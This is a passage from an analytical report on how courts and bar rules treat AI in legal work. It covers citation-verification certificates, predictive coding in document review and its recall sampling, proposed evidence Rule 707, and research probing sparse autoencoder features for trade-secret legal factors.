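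Starr's order allowed a party who believed that an AI platform was accurate and reliable enough for legal briefing to ask his permission to use it and explain why. A lawyer could have supported the request with error rates or, in principle, with research on the model's internals. Without that permission, neither would have counted as a check, because the certificate required a human being to check the output against traditional sources. The civil courts of Bexar County, Texas, similarly require lawyers to verify AI output through "traditional (non-A.I.) legal sources". New York's phrase "independently ensure" is vaguer, but asking the tool whether the cases it cited are real would almost certainly not satisfy it.

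Judges have examined AI more closely when it is used in evidence. In *Matter of Weber* (2024), an expert before a New York judge had used Microsoft's Copilot to check a damages calculation but could not explain how it reached its output. The judge tried a similar calculation on three court computers and got three slightly different answers. He held that lawyers must disclose AI-generated evidence before offering it, so that the court can examine its reliability.

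The committee also wanted explanations for some tools that courts themselves use, such as COMPAS. This program estimates a defendant's risk of reoffending, and its workings are not public. The committee wrote that judges and litigants need to understand how such a tool reaches its conclusions and need a way to test and challenge them.

It was reasonable to demand more explanation of COMPAS than of a lawyer's chatbot. A defendant given a risk score cannot check whether it is correct, and may lose his liberty because of it. A brief contains its own reasons and citations, which the opponent and the judge can check without knowing what wrote them. But even for COMPAS, publishing the factors and their weights would address much of the complaint, and that is a much simpler explanation than tracing circuits in a language model.

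### When a client must be told

A lawyer who doesn't have to tell the court about using AI may still have to tell the client. Under Opinion 512, Rule 1.4 imposes no general duty to tell clients, as Legal AI Governance's *ABA Formal Opinion 512* explains. But a lawyer must answer a client who asks, and follow any disclosure terms in the engagement letter or the client's guidelines. The lawyer must also consult the client if the tool's output will influence a significant decision in the case. The ABA committee's examples were relying on AI to evaluate the likely outcome of a lawsuit or to help choose a jury.

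The committee reasoned that a client would want to know whether the lawyer was exercising independent judgment or "deferring to the output of a GAI tool" (generative AI). Adams (2024) makes the same point in a post for Ohio State University's law school. Suppose a client is deciding whether to accept a settlement, and a tool estimates a 70 per cent chance of winning. If the lawyer recommends refusing mainly because of that figure, the lawyer must tell the client where it came from. The case for telling the client is weaker if the lawyer used the tool only to find court decisions, then read them and formed an estimate without it.

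A duty to inform a client about AI use differs in kind from a duty to inform a court. A judge can hold the lawyer responsible for a brief's contents, whoever drafted it, but a client is paying for the lawyer's judgment and may not be getting it.

To make an informed decision, the client would need to know how often the tool's estimates had been right in similar cases and whether the lawyer agreed with this one. An account of the model's features would rarely help, though it could matter if it showed that the estimate depended on something irrelevant, such as the client's surname.

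A lawyer needs a client's informed consent before entering the client's confidential information into a tool that learns from what users type. The ABA committee said that a standard clause in the engagement letter was not enough. The lawyer has to explain the risk that the information will reach other people, but the client does not need to know how the model computes an answer. The lawyer should be able to find out what the vendor does with the information from its terms and policies.

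### Williams's criticism of New York's rules

James Bryan Williams, who works at a New York appellate court, argued in 2026 that the state's rules and guidance require evidence that does not exist. In the documents that Williams collected, a course tells lawyers to ask whether a tool has "a known error rate" and whether that rate is acceptable. A state bar report advises legal aid organisations to track error rates, and experts on court technology tell courts to find independent tests or conduct their own. Without shared evidence, each organisation runs a small test in its own way, so nobody can compare the results.

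Williams argues that institutions have instead accepted procedure, such as a certificate of review. The certificate shows that a review took place, but not how good it was. Suppose each citation a tool produces has an independent 2 per cent chance of being invented, and a lawyer files a brief with 30 citations from the tool. If the lawyer's review catches 95 per cent of the invented ones, the brief has about a 3 per cent chance of still containing at least one. If the review catches only half, the chance is 26 per cent, but the certificate would be identical.

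The criticism is less convincing against Part 161 than against the other sources, because the explicit requests for error rates come from the bar report and the training courses. The model rule calls vaguely for lawyers to understand a tool's capabilities and limitations, but its specific requirement concerns fabricated material. A lawyer can meet most of that requirement by looking up every authority and quotation, without knowing how often the tool invents them.

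The best reply to Williams is that certification is meant to assign responsibility, not to measure reliability. Courts have always accepted briefs drafted by junior lawyers without asking for the lawyers' error rates, because someone signed the briefs. The signature lets the judge hold the signer responsible without first working out how an error arose, and it gives the signer a reason to check. In *Johnson*, Lunsford and Cranford each left the citations to whoever had added them. A rule requiring the signer to certify a review would have made it clear to Cranford that he was responsible for checking them.

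Williams accepts this account of what a certificate does. He writes that a lawyer who certifies a filing "takes personal responsibility for the filing, whatever the tool produced", but he objects that being responsible does not help the lawyer know where to look. This is a fair point about work that takes a lot of effort to check, and a reviewer cannot reliably notice an important case that the tool left out. Someone who must answer for the result has good reason to want error rates, which signing a certificate does not provide.

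The court system tells its judges and employees in an internal policy that general-purpose AI programs are "not suitable for legal writing and legal research", while Part 161 lets lawyers and litigants use them if they check the results. Lawyers can usually do that checking, but people without lawyers sign under the same model rule, often with no legal training or subscription to a legal database. Holding them responsible gives them a reason to check but not the means, and Williams's criticism is strongest in their case. The Advisory Committee on Artificial Intelligence recognised part of the problem and was considering written guidance and videos for these litigants.

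## Document-review software accepted on measured accuracy

In a large lawsuit, each side has to search its own files, which may include millions of emails, for documents the other side has requested. US courts have let lawyers leave much of this search to software since 2012, so ten years before ChatGPT, judges had to decide what justifies relying on a classifier.

Lawyers call the method technology-assisted review (TAR) or predictive coding. Experienced lawyers first read a few thousand documents and mark whether each one is responsive, meaning that it falls within the opponent's request. The software learns which properties go with each mark and scores the rest, for example from 0 to 100. The lawyers read some of the high-scoring documents, correct the mistakes and retrain the software. When further rounds stop changing the results much, they choose a cut-off score. They usually read the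 documents above it before handing them over, but nobody reads most of those below it.

### Da Silva Moore v. Publicis

Five women sued the advertising group Publicis and its public relations subsidiary, MSL, for sex discrimination. MSL had about three million emails to search. Both sides accepted that MSL could use TAR but disagreed about how. Judge Andrew Peck of the federal court in Manhattan settled the dispute in *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe et al* (2012), apparently the first opinion to approve the method.

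MSL had wanted to review and hand over only the 40,000 highest-ranked documents, at an estimated $5 each. Peck called this a "pig in a poke", because nobody yet knew what lay below the cut-off. Under the protocol he approved, MSL's lawyers would:

1. read a random sample of 2,399 emails to estimate how many in the whole collection were relevant;
2. build a training set, mostly from keyword searches, including 4,000 documents found with the plaintiffs' own keywords;
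3. train the software over seven rounds, reading at least 500 of its suggestions each time, with permission to stop early if a round barely changed the results and found nothing highly relevant;
4. read another 2,399 documents, chosen at random from those the software had rejected.

The plaintiffs would see every document MSL's lawyers read in these steps, including the irrelevant ones, except those that were privileged (protected as confidential legal communications). They could then dispute how the lawyers had marked those documents.

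The sample size comes from the usual formula for estimating a share to within 2 percentage points at 95 per cent confidence:

$$n = \frac{1.96^2 \times 0.5 \times 0.5}{0.02^2} \approx 2{,}401$$

A small correction for a collection of three million emails reduces the required sample to 2,399. A margin of 2 percentage points on that collection is 60,000 emails. The margin is much smaller when relevant documents are rare. If all 2,399 documents sampled from the rejected ones were irrelevant, the lawyers could be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about one in 800 of all the rejected documents was relevant, which could still mean up to about 3,750 emails.

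The plaintiffs argued that MSL's lawyers could not certify such a search as complete. Peck answered that no lawyer could honestly certify that for three million emails, whatever the search method, and that Rule 26(g), the discovery counterpart of Rule 11, does not require it. For responses to an opponent's requests, the rule requires a reasonable inquiry and takes cost into account.

The plaintiffs also complained that nobody had fixed in advance how many missed documents would be too many. Peck preferred to wait for the results, since one highly relevant email among the rejected documents might justify retraining the software, while several repetitive ones might not matter. But the plaintiffs had a point, because without a target MSL could argue afterwards that whatever it had achieved was good enough. District Judge Andrew Carter upheld Peck's orders that April, according to *District Court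 Judge Adopts Orders Approving Use of Predictive Coding*.

In the opinion, Peck quoted an article he had written in 2011. If someone challenged the software, he wrote, he might be "less interested in the science behind the 'black box'" than in whether it had found responsive documents with reasonably high recall and precision. He also wanted proof of a sound process, with quality checks.

Peck gave his approval partly because the alternatives were poor. He cited research in which human reviewers agreed only about 70 to 75 per cent of the time. In a 1985 study by David Blair and M. E. Maron, experienced searchers searched 40,000 documents about a transit accident and believed they had found at least 75 per cent of the relevant ones, but on average they had found 20 per cent.

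### Rio Tinto v. Vale

Three years later, in *Rio Tinto PLC v. Vale, S.A. et al*, a lawsuit between two mining companies, Peck (2015) called it "black letter law" that courts will let a party use TAR on its own documents. Judges still disagreed about whether that party had to show its opponent the documents used to train the software. Some had required it, and another had found no authority to require it.

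Showing the training documents to an opponent can help catch mistakes. In *Bridgestone v. IBM*, a case Peck described, the parties found that some documents marked non-responsive were responsive. But he thought an opponent could also judge the search by its results, using an estimate of recall, any obvious gaps in the documents it received, and a sample of the rejected documents. He added that the initial training set matters much less when the software keeps learning from each new batch that the lawyers mark.

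Peck also warned against holding TAR to a higher standard than keyword searches or human review, because parties would then avoid it for fear of spending more on disputes over its use than they saved on document review. Courts could easily make this mistake with any new tool, since few people measure how well the old method worked.

Rio Tinto and Vale agreed to exchange the documents they used to train their review software. Each also had to disclose the software's name, publisher and version number, describe the process, and make a technical expert available for questions. Before handing over documents, each had to read a random sample of those the software had rejected, use it to estimate recall (the share of all relevant documents that the software had found), and report the result.

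### The Broiler Chicken protocol

*In re Broiler Chicken Antitrust Litigation* (Gilbert, 2018), an order in a large Chicago case, made the final check a blind test. Maura Grossman signed it as special master, an outside expert who helps a judge manage a case. Peck had appointed her to the same role in *Rio Tinto*. In a further S.D.N.Y. order in that case, *Rio Tinto PLC v. Vale, S.A. et al* (2015), he described her as one of the most knowledgeable lawyers on TAR.

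Once a party believes it has found substantially all the responsive documents, it divides the collection into three groups and samples each at random.

| Group | Sample | What the sample estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Documents the review identified as responsive | 500 | Responsive documents found |
| Documents a human reviewer marked non-responsive | 500 | Responsive documents that reviewers misjudged |
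| Documents the software excluded from human review | 2,000 | Responsive documents that nobody read |

The party mixes the 3,000 documents together and removes any sign of which group they came from. A lawyer who knows the case then marks each one again, without seeing the earlier marks. If $N$ is the size of a group and $r$ the share of its sample that this lawyer finds responsive, then:

$$\text{recall} \approx \frac{N_1 r_1}{N_1 r_1 + N_2 r_2 + N_3 r_3}$$

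The opponent and the special master receive this estimate, a table of results for all 3,000 documents, and copies of any non-privileged responsive documents the party had missed. The two sides then discuss whether the review is substantially complete. If many important documents remain, the party continues the review and repeats the test as needed. If the sides can't agree, the special master decides.

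According to Gilbert, a recall estimate of around 70 to 80 per cent is consistent with an adequate review. Adequacy also depends on whether the missed documents were important or only duplicates and marginal ones, so a review may be adequate below that range or inadequate above it. The order applies the same test, with samples of 500 and 2,500, when people do the whole review without software. This follows Peck's advice about equal standards.

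The test covers only the documents left after the parties narrow the collection by keywords and other criteria. If keywords kept 80 per cent of the responsive documents and the review found 80 per cent of those, the opponent would receive 64 per cent of the responsive documents, but the reported recall would be 80 per cent. Gilbert dealt with keywords separately, through rounds of negotiation between the parties.

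### A worked example

Suppose a party has 100,000 documents and produces (hands over) 10,000 of them, with a precision of 80 per cent. It has therefore found 8,000 responsive documents. Its lawyers read a random sample of 1,500 from the other 90,000 and find 15 that are responsive. That is 1 per cent, so the party has missed about 900, and its recall is

$$\frac{8{,}000}{8{,}000 + 900} \approx 0.90$$

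Another sample of 1,500 might have contained 10 responsive documents, or 20. The usual 95 per cent margin for a share of 1 per cent is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.01 \times 0.99}{1{,}500}} \approx 0.005$$

or half a percentage point. The party has therefore missed somewhere between about 450 and 1,350 documents, and its recall is between 86 and 95 per cent. An exact calculation, which is better suited to such small counts, gives 84 to 94 per cent. To halve the margin, the lawyers would have to read four times as many documents.

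The precision figure is also an estimate, but its error has less effect on the recall estimate. If it came from a sample of 500, its margin of error would be about 3.5 points, which would change the recall estimate by less than half a point.

A low rate of responsive documents in the rejected pile can be misleading on its own. If the party had produced only 1,000 documents, with the same precision and the same 1 per cent rate among the rest, it would have found 800 responsive documents and missed 990, a recall of 45 per cent.

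Mistakes by the person reading the sample can matter more than sampling error. A lawyer who wrongly marks one in a hundred irrelevant documents as responsive would find about 15 supposedly responsive documents in the sample even if the software had missed none. This is a good reason to require, as Gilbert does, that the reader be a lawyer who knows the case. The blind reading addresses a different problem, the temptation to agree with the earlier marks.

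### Whether anyone asked for the software's reasons

Neither Peck nor Gilbert required anyone to explain why the software classified a particular document as it did. Gilbert asked for the name of the software and its vendor, general descriptions of the process and of the documents it covered, and the planned quality checks. Peck would not even have made lawyers explain why they had marked a training document as responsive; they only had to disclose how they had marked it.

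In *Rio Tinto*, the software's scores might have been easy to explain. The parties' letter to Peck said that Deloitte's software used LibLinear, a library of linear classifiers. Like a linear probe, such a classifier computes a weighted sum, but typically of the words in a document. Anyone with the weights can see which words raised or lowered a document's score. Yet the agreed protocol required only a description of the software and access to an expert. The difficulty of getting reasons therefore doesn't explain the lack of interest in them.

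An explanation could still have helped with rare documents. A handful of emails may decide an antitrust case. If 20 of them lie among 900,000 rejected documents, a sample of 2,000 has only about a 4 per cent chance of including one. If the lawyers learned from the weights that the software gave low scores to very short messages, because the training set contained few important short messages, they could search those messages separately.

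### How far the analogy with generative AI goes

A lawyer can also sort documents with a language model by giving it the opponent's request and asking whether each document falls within that request. Gilbert's test would suit this use with little change, because it measures results and already applies to human reviewers.

With a language model, writing and revising instructions replaces much of the work of training a classifier. A lawyer who revises the instructions until the model does well on one sample needs a fresh sample for the final estimate, since the instructions may fit the first one unusually well. The version number, which Rio Tinto and Vale had to disclose, also becomes more important, because if the vendor replaces the model during the review, the lawyer should sample each version's output separately.

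Williams argues that statistical methods do not apply to generated documents, in contrast to document review, which has a closed population and a known denominator. Strictly, only the total number of documents is known. The number of responsive documents, which is the denominator of recall, has to be estimated from a sample. But document review does have a fixed set of documents to sample from, while a brief comes with no comparable set of arguments that the model considered and rejected.

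On this test, the bulk contract summaries in Opinion 512 are close to document review, as are extracting renewal dates from a thousand leases and flagging privileged emails. In each case, a lawyer can redo a random sample of the work and count the errors. Advice on whether to settle a case is more like a brief. The lawyer can check its facts and authorities, but it isn't part of a larger batch whose error rate would show whether the advice is sound.

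Published decisions form a closed set, so a legal research tool's recall, the share of relevant decisions it finds, can in principle be calculated. But suppose that ten decisions out of five million matter to a question and the tool finds eight. A random sample of 2,000 from the rest would have less than one chance in a thousand of including either of the two it missed. To measure recall, someone would have to test the tool on questions for which experts had already found the important cases.

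The cost of checking is a more important difference than the shape of the population. Peck accepted TAR because reading three million emails would have been very expensive and probably no more accurate. Looking up a citation costs little and almost always gives the right answer. A lawyer could not successfully defend a brief with 20 per cent false citations by pointing out that courts accept 80 per cent recall in document review.

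A lawsuit also has an opponent with a strong interest in finding the missing documents, and Gilbert's order gives that opponent the test results to examine. When a client receives 2,000 contract summaries, there is usually no such opponent to check them. Lawyers who want to rely on sampling for such work should at least use blind reading too and keep a record of the results that someone else can check.

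### Proposed Rule 707

When a party offers an AI system's conclusion as evidence at trial, judges are likely to ask more about how the system works. The plaintiffs in *Da Silva Moore* argued that Peck should apply Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence and the Supreme Court's *Daubert* decision, under which judges keep unreliable expert testimony from juries. Peck replied that these govern evidence at trial, and that whether a jury may see an email does not depend on how someone found it. But if a company wanted to tell the jury that, according to its software, only 2 per cent of its emails discussed prices, the software's conclusion would itself be the evidence.

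Rule 702 would apply if an expert relied on that conclusion in testimony, but it is less clear that the rule would apply if the company offered the conclusion without an expert. The federal judiciary's Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules proposed Rule 707 to close this gap. The committee's *Evidence Rules Agenda Book* (2026) records two hearings and more than 70 written comments on the proposal. The committee then revised it, and its chair set out the new draft in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026).

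Under the draft, the party offering the evidence would have to meet Rule 702's requirements by showing that the output will help the judge or jury, is based on sufficient facts or data, comes from reliable principles and methods, and reflects a reliable application of them to the case. The party would ordinarily have to provide an expert to explain how the system "reliably produced the evidence", even if the jury never heard from that expert. A judge could accept other proof only in exceptional circumstances. The committee's draft note gives the example of convincing validation tests and objective studies that indicate a low error rate.

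A mechanistic explanation could help a party show that its method is reliable. Under the draft note, judges should consider whether the opponent has received enough information about "how and why the process works". If nobody can explain how a system reached its result, the judge should usually find that the party has not shown the method to be reliable. No professional duty or filing rule for lawyers comes as close to requiring an account of a model's inner workings.

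Even here, a mechanistic explanation would be neither strictly necessary nor sufficient. According to Furman's report, a party could overcome the lack of an explanation by having an expert describe how the system was trained and by showing, for example through validation studies, that it has a low error rate. Judges would also consider whether the training data suited the case, whether anyone had validated the system in similar circumstances, and whether independent evaluators had examined it. An expert who presented a mechanistic explanation would have to show that it was reliable.

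The draft note attributes unexplainable results to a machine that "has developed the ability to program itself". This describes a language model poorly, because its developers run the training. If the committee keeps that wording, lawyers will probably argue about which systems it covers.

Commenters disagreed about how much an explanation should matter. Some wanted to require an expert in every case, while others thought unbiased validation tests could be enough. The committee's compromise is reasonable, because a judge will often need an expert to tell whether a validation study's conditions match those of the case. Commenters also disagreed about whether to have a rule at all. The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association argued that parties already offer AI evidence without experts, especially in criminal cases, but a few commenters thought there was no problem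 to solve yet.

The advisory committee decided on 7 May 2026 not to move proposed FRE 707 forward, and the revised version would need a new round of public comment. In June, the Standing Committee, which oversees the advisory committee, sent the rule back for revision and further study, according to Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) said that any version was more than three years from taking effect, at the earliest. The advisory committee scheduled a symposium for October 2026 on whether the rule is needed, according to LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration*. The prospects for AI rules in general also look poor. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the judiciary's project.

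## An experiment that located legal concepts inside language models

Under proposed Rule 707, judges would consider how an AI system works. In October 2026, Zhang and Ashley of the University of Pittsburgh reported where they had found signals for 26 legal concepts inside three language models. Their paper, *Where Do Legal Factors Live in LLMs?* (2026), gives the clearest idea so far of what an explanation based on features would look like in law.

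### Trade-secret disputes in 26 factors

The concepts come from CATO, a 1990s program for teaching students to argue from earlier cases. CATO deals with trade secrets, such as a confidential formula or manufacturing process, and describes each dispute by its factors, which are typical fact patterns that favour one side. According to *Using Issues to Explain Legal Decisions* (2021), thirteen factors favour the plaintiff, who claims that someone took the secret, and thirteen favour the defendant. For example, the plaintiff's case is stronger if the defendant paid one of the plaintiff's employees to change jobs and bring information along, and weaker if the plaintiff had no security measures.

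Lawyers can use factors to compare cases. One side cites a precedent with factors similar to those in the current case, the other points to a factor that only one of the two cases has, and the first side tries to play down the difference.

Zhang and Ashley began with definitions that legal experts had written decades earlier and looked for features that matched them, rather than finding features first and labelling them afterwards. The definitions gave them an independent standard for judging whether a feature was labelled correctly.

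### How the experiment worked

Real court judgments mix many factors, so Zhang and Ashley used short artificial passages. One language model wrote passages of two to four sentences, a second labelled each passage against all 26 definitions, and a third settled disagreements. The researchers kept a passage only if this process confirmed the intended factor and any additional factor followed from the intended one. That left 6,992 passages with a factor and 901 without one. In an audit of 220 passages, human labels assigned without sight of the models' labels matched them on 217.

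The researchers ran the passages through Qwen3-1.7B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2 2B, open models with about 2 to 8 billion parameters. They recorded activations at three depths in each model and averaged them over each passage. They used half the passages to fit classifiers and the other half to test them.

They first tested whether a linear probe could read each factor from the full activations. It could do so almost perfectly, with an AUC of at least 0.998 at the best layer for every factor in every model.

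The researchers then tested whether a few features would be enough, using published sparse autoencoders with between 16,384 and 65,536 features per layer. Those for the Qwen models came from *Qwen-Scope* (2026), a free collection. For each factor, the researchers ranked the features in a layer by how well each separated the training passages. They then fitted a new classifier to the best feature alone, and another to the best five. For comparison, they also drew five features at random, twenty times. The table gives the mean AUC across the 26 factors at each model's middle layer.

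| Model | Five random features | Best feature | Best five features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.551 | 0.944 | 0.986 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.534 | 0.954 | 0.988 |
| Gemma-2 2B | 0.578 | 0.950 | 0.986 |

Some factors were easier to find than others. A single feature for deception by the defendant, at its best layer, scored 0.999 or more in all three models. A single feature for using materials under confidentiality restrictions scored between 0.861 and 0.911, and it took five features to reach about 0.97.

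Zhang and Ashley published a layer and feature number for each factor in each model, 78 locations in all. They chose the layers using the test passages, which makes the scores at those locations too high. The effect is probably small, since the next-best layer typically scored about 0.01 lower.

### Concepts or wording

Zhang and Ashley trained a much simpler classifier on only the words and pairs of adjacent words in each passage, giving more weight to rarer ones. It did almost as well as the full activations, with an AUC that was also nearly perfect.

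Three of the four published passages illustrating the factor for having no security measures contain the phrase "on a shared drive with no access controls", although the four vary in industry, type of information and style. The test passages came from the same process as the training passages, so a classifier could do well by learning such phrases. Zhang and Ashley acknowledge that the probe result does not separate a factor from its wording. They propose harder passages that change the legal facts while keeping the words similar, for example by having someone other than the plaintiff take the security measures.

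Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, ran tests of this kind on features that seemed to mark reasoning. They picked features that were much more active on reasoning than on ordinary text, then inserted a few of the words most associated with each feature into ordinary text. Depending on the model and data, this raised the activation of 45 to 90 per cent of the features. For 248 of the remaining features, another language model wrote ordinary text that activated them and paraphrases of real reasoning that did not. None of the 248 qualified as a genuine reasoning feature.

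Legal factors are more concrete than reasoning, so their features may do better. Ma and colleagues also accept that information about reasoning may be spread over many features. But a researcher could easily run the same test on a legal feature by adding "reverse engineering" to a passage about a leasing dispute and checking whether the feature becomes active.

### One feature for two legal questions

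In Qwen3-1.7B, feature 20148 in layer 7 was the best single predictor of two factors: that a competitor could learn the information by reverse engineering (taking a product apart to see how it works), and that the defendant actually did so.

The law distinguishes between whether a product could be reverse-engineered easily and whether the defendant actually reverse-engineered it. Under the federal definitions in the U.S. Code's *§1839. Definitions* (2021), information is a trade secret only if, among other things, it is not "readily ascertainable through proper means", so the ease of reverse engineering bears on whether there is a secret. Whether the defendant reverse-engineered the product bears on how they got the information, because the same section excludes reverse engineering from "improper means". A defendant who stole the plans cannot use the defense that they could have worked them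 out honestly. An archived manual for federal prosecutors, the U.S. Department of Justice's *1136. Defenses*, makes this point about criminal cases, citing the 1988 decision in *Telerate v. Caro*.

A feature can have a high AUC despite this confusion. In the test for actual reverse engineering, passages saying only that it was possible made up about one in 28 of the negative examples. A feature that ranked everything else perfectly but could not tell the two factors apart would still score about 0.98. The feature in Qwen3-1.7B scored 0.951. The test for the possibility of reverse engineering was probably even less revealing, because Zhang and Ashley excluded any passage whose factor implied the one they were testing from the negatives, and actual reverse engineering implies that it was possible.

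In the other two models, each of these factors had a different best feature. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that either feature can distinguish the two factors. A larger model also doesn't always have separate best features for related factors. In both Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2 2B, the same feature best predicted both that information was available from public sources and that the plaintiff had disclosed it in a public forum.

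### How reliable features are in general

A lawyer or expert who cites a numbered feature needs to know whether it would turn up again if someone repeated the work. Zhang and Ashley checked part of this by redrawing the training passages for Qwen3-8B three times and reselecting the best five features each time. For 22 of the 26 factors, the sets overlapped enough to meet the researchers' threshold, roughly four shared features out of five. The sets for the other four factors varied more, but they drew on the same eight or nine features, and the classifiers remained accurate.

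That check kept the autoencoder fixed. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders on the same model and data, changing only the random starting values. Only 30 per cent of the features in a large autoencoder for Llama 3 8B were shared across these runs. Features varied more between runs in TopK autoencoders, which keep only a fixed number of the strongest features for each token. The Qwen autoencoders in the legal study are of this type.

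Later work makes the problem look less serious. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders on the small model GPT-2 and found that, on average, a feature reappeared in about three-quarters of the other runs. The stable features carried most of the information the model needed to predict text, while the unstable ones tended to respond to word fragments, capital letters or punctuation. Very small autoencoders are even more consistent. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025), 93.3 per cent of the features in a 15-feature autoencoder matched across runs. But the published number alone does not show whether feature 20148 is stable.

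A feature can also fail to respond to text that it should respond to. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, had a language model write new texts resembling those that activate a feature, then counted how often the feature responded. Of the 1,347 features with a clear meaning in their Gemma 2 2B autoencoder, most did well, but 82 responded to at most half of the new texts, including 23 that responded to at most a fifth. In autoencoders with more features, the features responded less often on average.

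Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, found one cause in TopK autoencoders, which keep only the most active features for each token. Rare features often rank barely high enough to be kept, so a slight rewording can let another feature displace them. In GPT-2, rare features stayed active after a paraphrase about 65 per cent of the time when the autoencoder kept 32 features per token, but only about 50 per cent of the time when it kept 128, even though it then reconstructed the activations more accurately. The Qwen autoencoders keep 100. Averaging over a whole passage, as Zhang and Ashley did, probably helps, since a feature that drops out at one word may be active at another.

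The most problematic result for the legal study concerns its comparison with random features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders with some parts fixed at random, so that those parts could learn little or nothing. The restricted autoencoders scored nearly as well as normal ones on how interpretable their features were (0.87 against 0.90) and on how well a few features could detect a concept (0.69 against 0.72). Gemma-2 2B was one of the models they used.

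Zhang and Ashley's comparison was easier to beat because they drew five random features from a normal autoencoder, and most features are unrelated to a given factor. The comparison shows that the choice of features matters. To show that the autoencoder had learned legal concepts, they would also have to pick the best five features from an autoencoder with random parts and get a clearly lower score.

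### Whether the model uses the feature

The legal study covers only passages that a model read. Zhang and Ashley did not suppress or amplify any feature to see whether the model's output changed, and they list that test among the next steps.

Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, argue that knowing when a feature is active does not reveal what it does in the computation. Their experiments show that the missing test of a feature's effect is feasible. They used the model's weights to predict which word a feature would promote, then switched the feature off. In 88 to 100 per cent of comparisons, this changed the model's score for that word more than switching off a similar feature with no clear link to particular words.

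Researchers have intervened on individual neurons, rather than features, in models answering legal questions. In *Neuron Level Analysis of Large Language Model in Legal Domain Reasoning*, Onami, Ma and colleagues (2026) ranked neurons by their influence on multiple-choice legal tests and switched off the top 0.5 per cent. On one English-language test, this reduced Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 67.8 per cent to 0.2 per cent. Switching off the same number of randomly chosen neurons left it at 65.0 per cent.

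The answers clearly depended on those neurons, but guessing would have scored far more than 0.2 per cent, so the model had probably lost the ability to give any usable answer, along with whatever law it knew. Switching off the neurons for one subject in the same model also ruined performance on nearly all the others. In Gemma-3-12B, the damage was mostly limited to the targeted subject, which is better evidence of specialised neurons. But even in that model, the experiment does not connect any neuron to a particular legal concept.

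*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) reviews 138 studies and sets out what evidence different claims need. Accurate prediction on new examples, compared with a sensible baseline, moderately supports the claim that a feature predicts something. A claim that the model uses the feature in its computation needs a targeted intervention, and preferably tests of alternative pathways, because an edit can change an answer by a route the model does not normally use. By this standard, Zhang and Ashley have good evidence that classifiers can predict factors from a few features on passages like theirs, but almost none that the models rely on those features.

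### What a lawyer could conclude from an active feature

Suppose a lawyer is defending a company accused of stealing a valve design. A tool built on Qwen3-1.7B summarises the client's file and shows that the "reverse engineering" feature was active while the model processed the file.

The lawyer can conclude that the file probably contains some language about reverse engineering. That language could be in any of these documents:

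- an engineer's note that the company bought a valve and took it apart
- an expert's opinion that anyone competent could work out the design from a finished valve
- a contract in which the company promised not to reverse-engineer the valve
- a witness statement that nobody at the company ever took one apart

The note supports a defence that the company obtained the design lawfully, and the opinion supports an argument that the design was never secret. The contract may hurt the client, and the witness statement contradicts the note. The same feature covers both the possibility and the act, and the published scores do not show how it responds to promises and denials.

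Even the conclusion about language is uncertain, because client files are much longer than the test passages. If the tool averaged the feature over 300 pages, one relevant paragraph would barely change the result. It could score each paragraph separately, but that would produce many false alarms. An AUC of 0.951 corresponds to catching about 88 per cent of relevant paragraphs while flagging about 12 per cent of the rest, if both sets of scores follow bell curves of equal width and the threshold lies halfway between them. In a file of 1,000 paragraphs, 10 of them about reverse engineering, the tool would flag about 9 of the 10 and about 120 others. These figures assume the feature works as well on real documents as on the artificial ones, which is unlikely.

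The signal also concerns only what the model read, so the model could register the engineer's note and still leave it out of the summary the lawyer relies on, attribute it to the wrong company, or change "could have" to "did". The lawyer has to compare the summary with the file to check for these errors. Before telling a court that the client reverse-engineered the valve, the lawyer also needs the evidentiary support that Rule 11 requires, such as the note, its date and the engineer's own account, because an active feature is not evidence of what happened to the valve.

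If the feature stays inactive, the lawyer can conclude even less. The engineer may have written "we stripped one down and measured the seat", and a feature that depends on familiar wording might not activate on that phrase.

The feature would be most useful if it was active but the summary never mentioned reverse engineering, which would give the lawyer a good reason to go back to the file. Searching the file for "reverse", "disassemble" and "took apart" would often serve the same purpose, and would take the lawyer straight to the relevant page.

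### How developers could use the features

This research is more useful to developers, who can study thousands of summaries and change the model. Zhang and Ashley suggest starting from errors that legal experts have found. If a summary leaves out the plaintiff's confidentiality measures, the developer can check whether a classifier detects that factor in the activations from the source document. If it doesn't, the model may have missed the fact, perhaps because of unusual wording. If it does, the model probably lost the fact while composing the summary. The first fault might call for different training examples and the second for different instructions, so the diagnosis could save time.

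For this job, a probe on the full activations works better than any single feature, since it scored higher. Features are more useful for suggesting confusions that nobody thought to look for, as Peng and colleagues would expect. For example, one feature predicts both possible and actual reverse engineering, so a developer could test whether the model confuses the two. The developer can write 200 short files that differ only in whether the reverse engineering was possible or actual, have the model summarise them, and count how often it gets this wrong. Suppressing the shared feature would then show whether it contributes to the errors. The count is a tool test, and a law firm could use its result without knowing about feature 20148.

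Recognising factors is also only the first step in legal analysis. In *Thinking Longer, Not Always Smarter*, Zhang, Grabmair and colleagues (2025) tested leading models of the time on pairs of trade-secret cases with the factors already listed. All the models found every relevant difference between the cases. They then had to identify the significant differences, which are those a lawyer could press and the opponent could not explain away with another factor. The best model's answer was completely correct in only 34 per cent of 253 problems. Newer models may do much better, but a classifier that confirmed the presence of each factor would not have revealed this failure.

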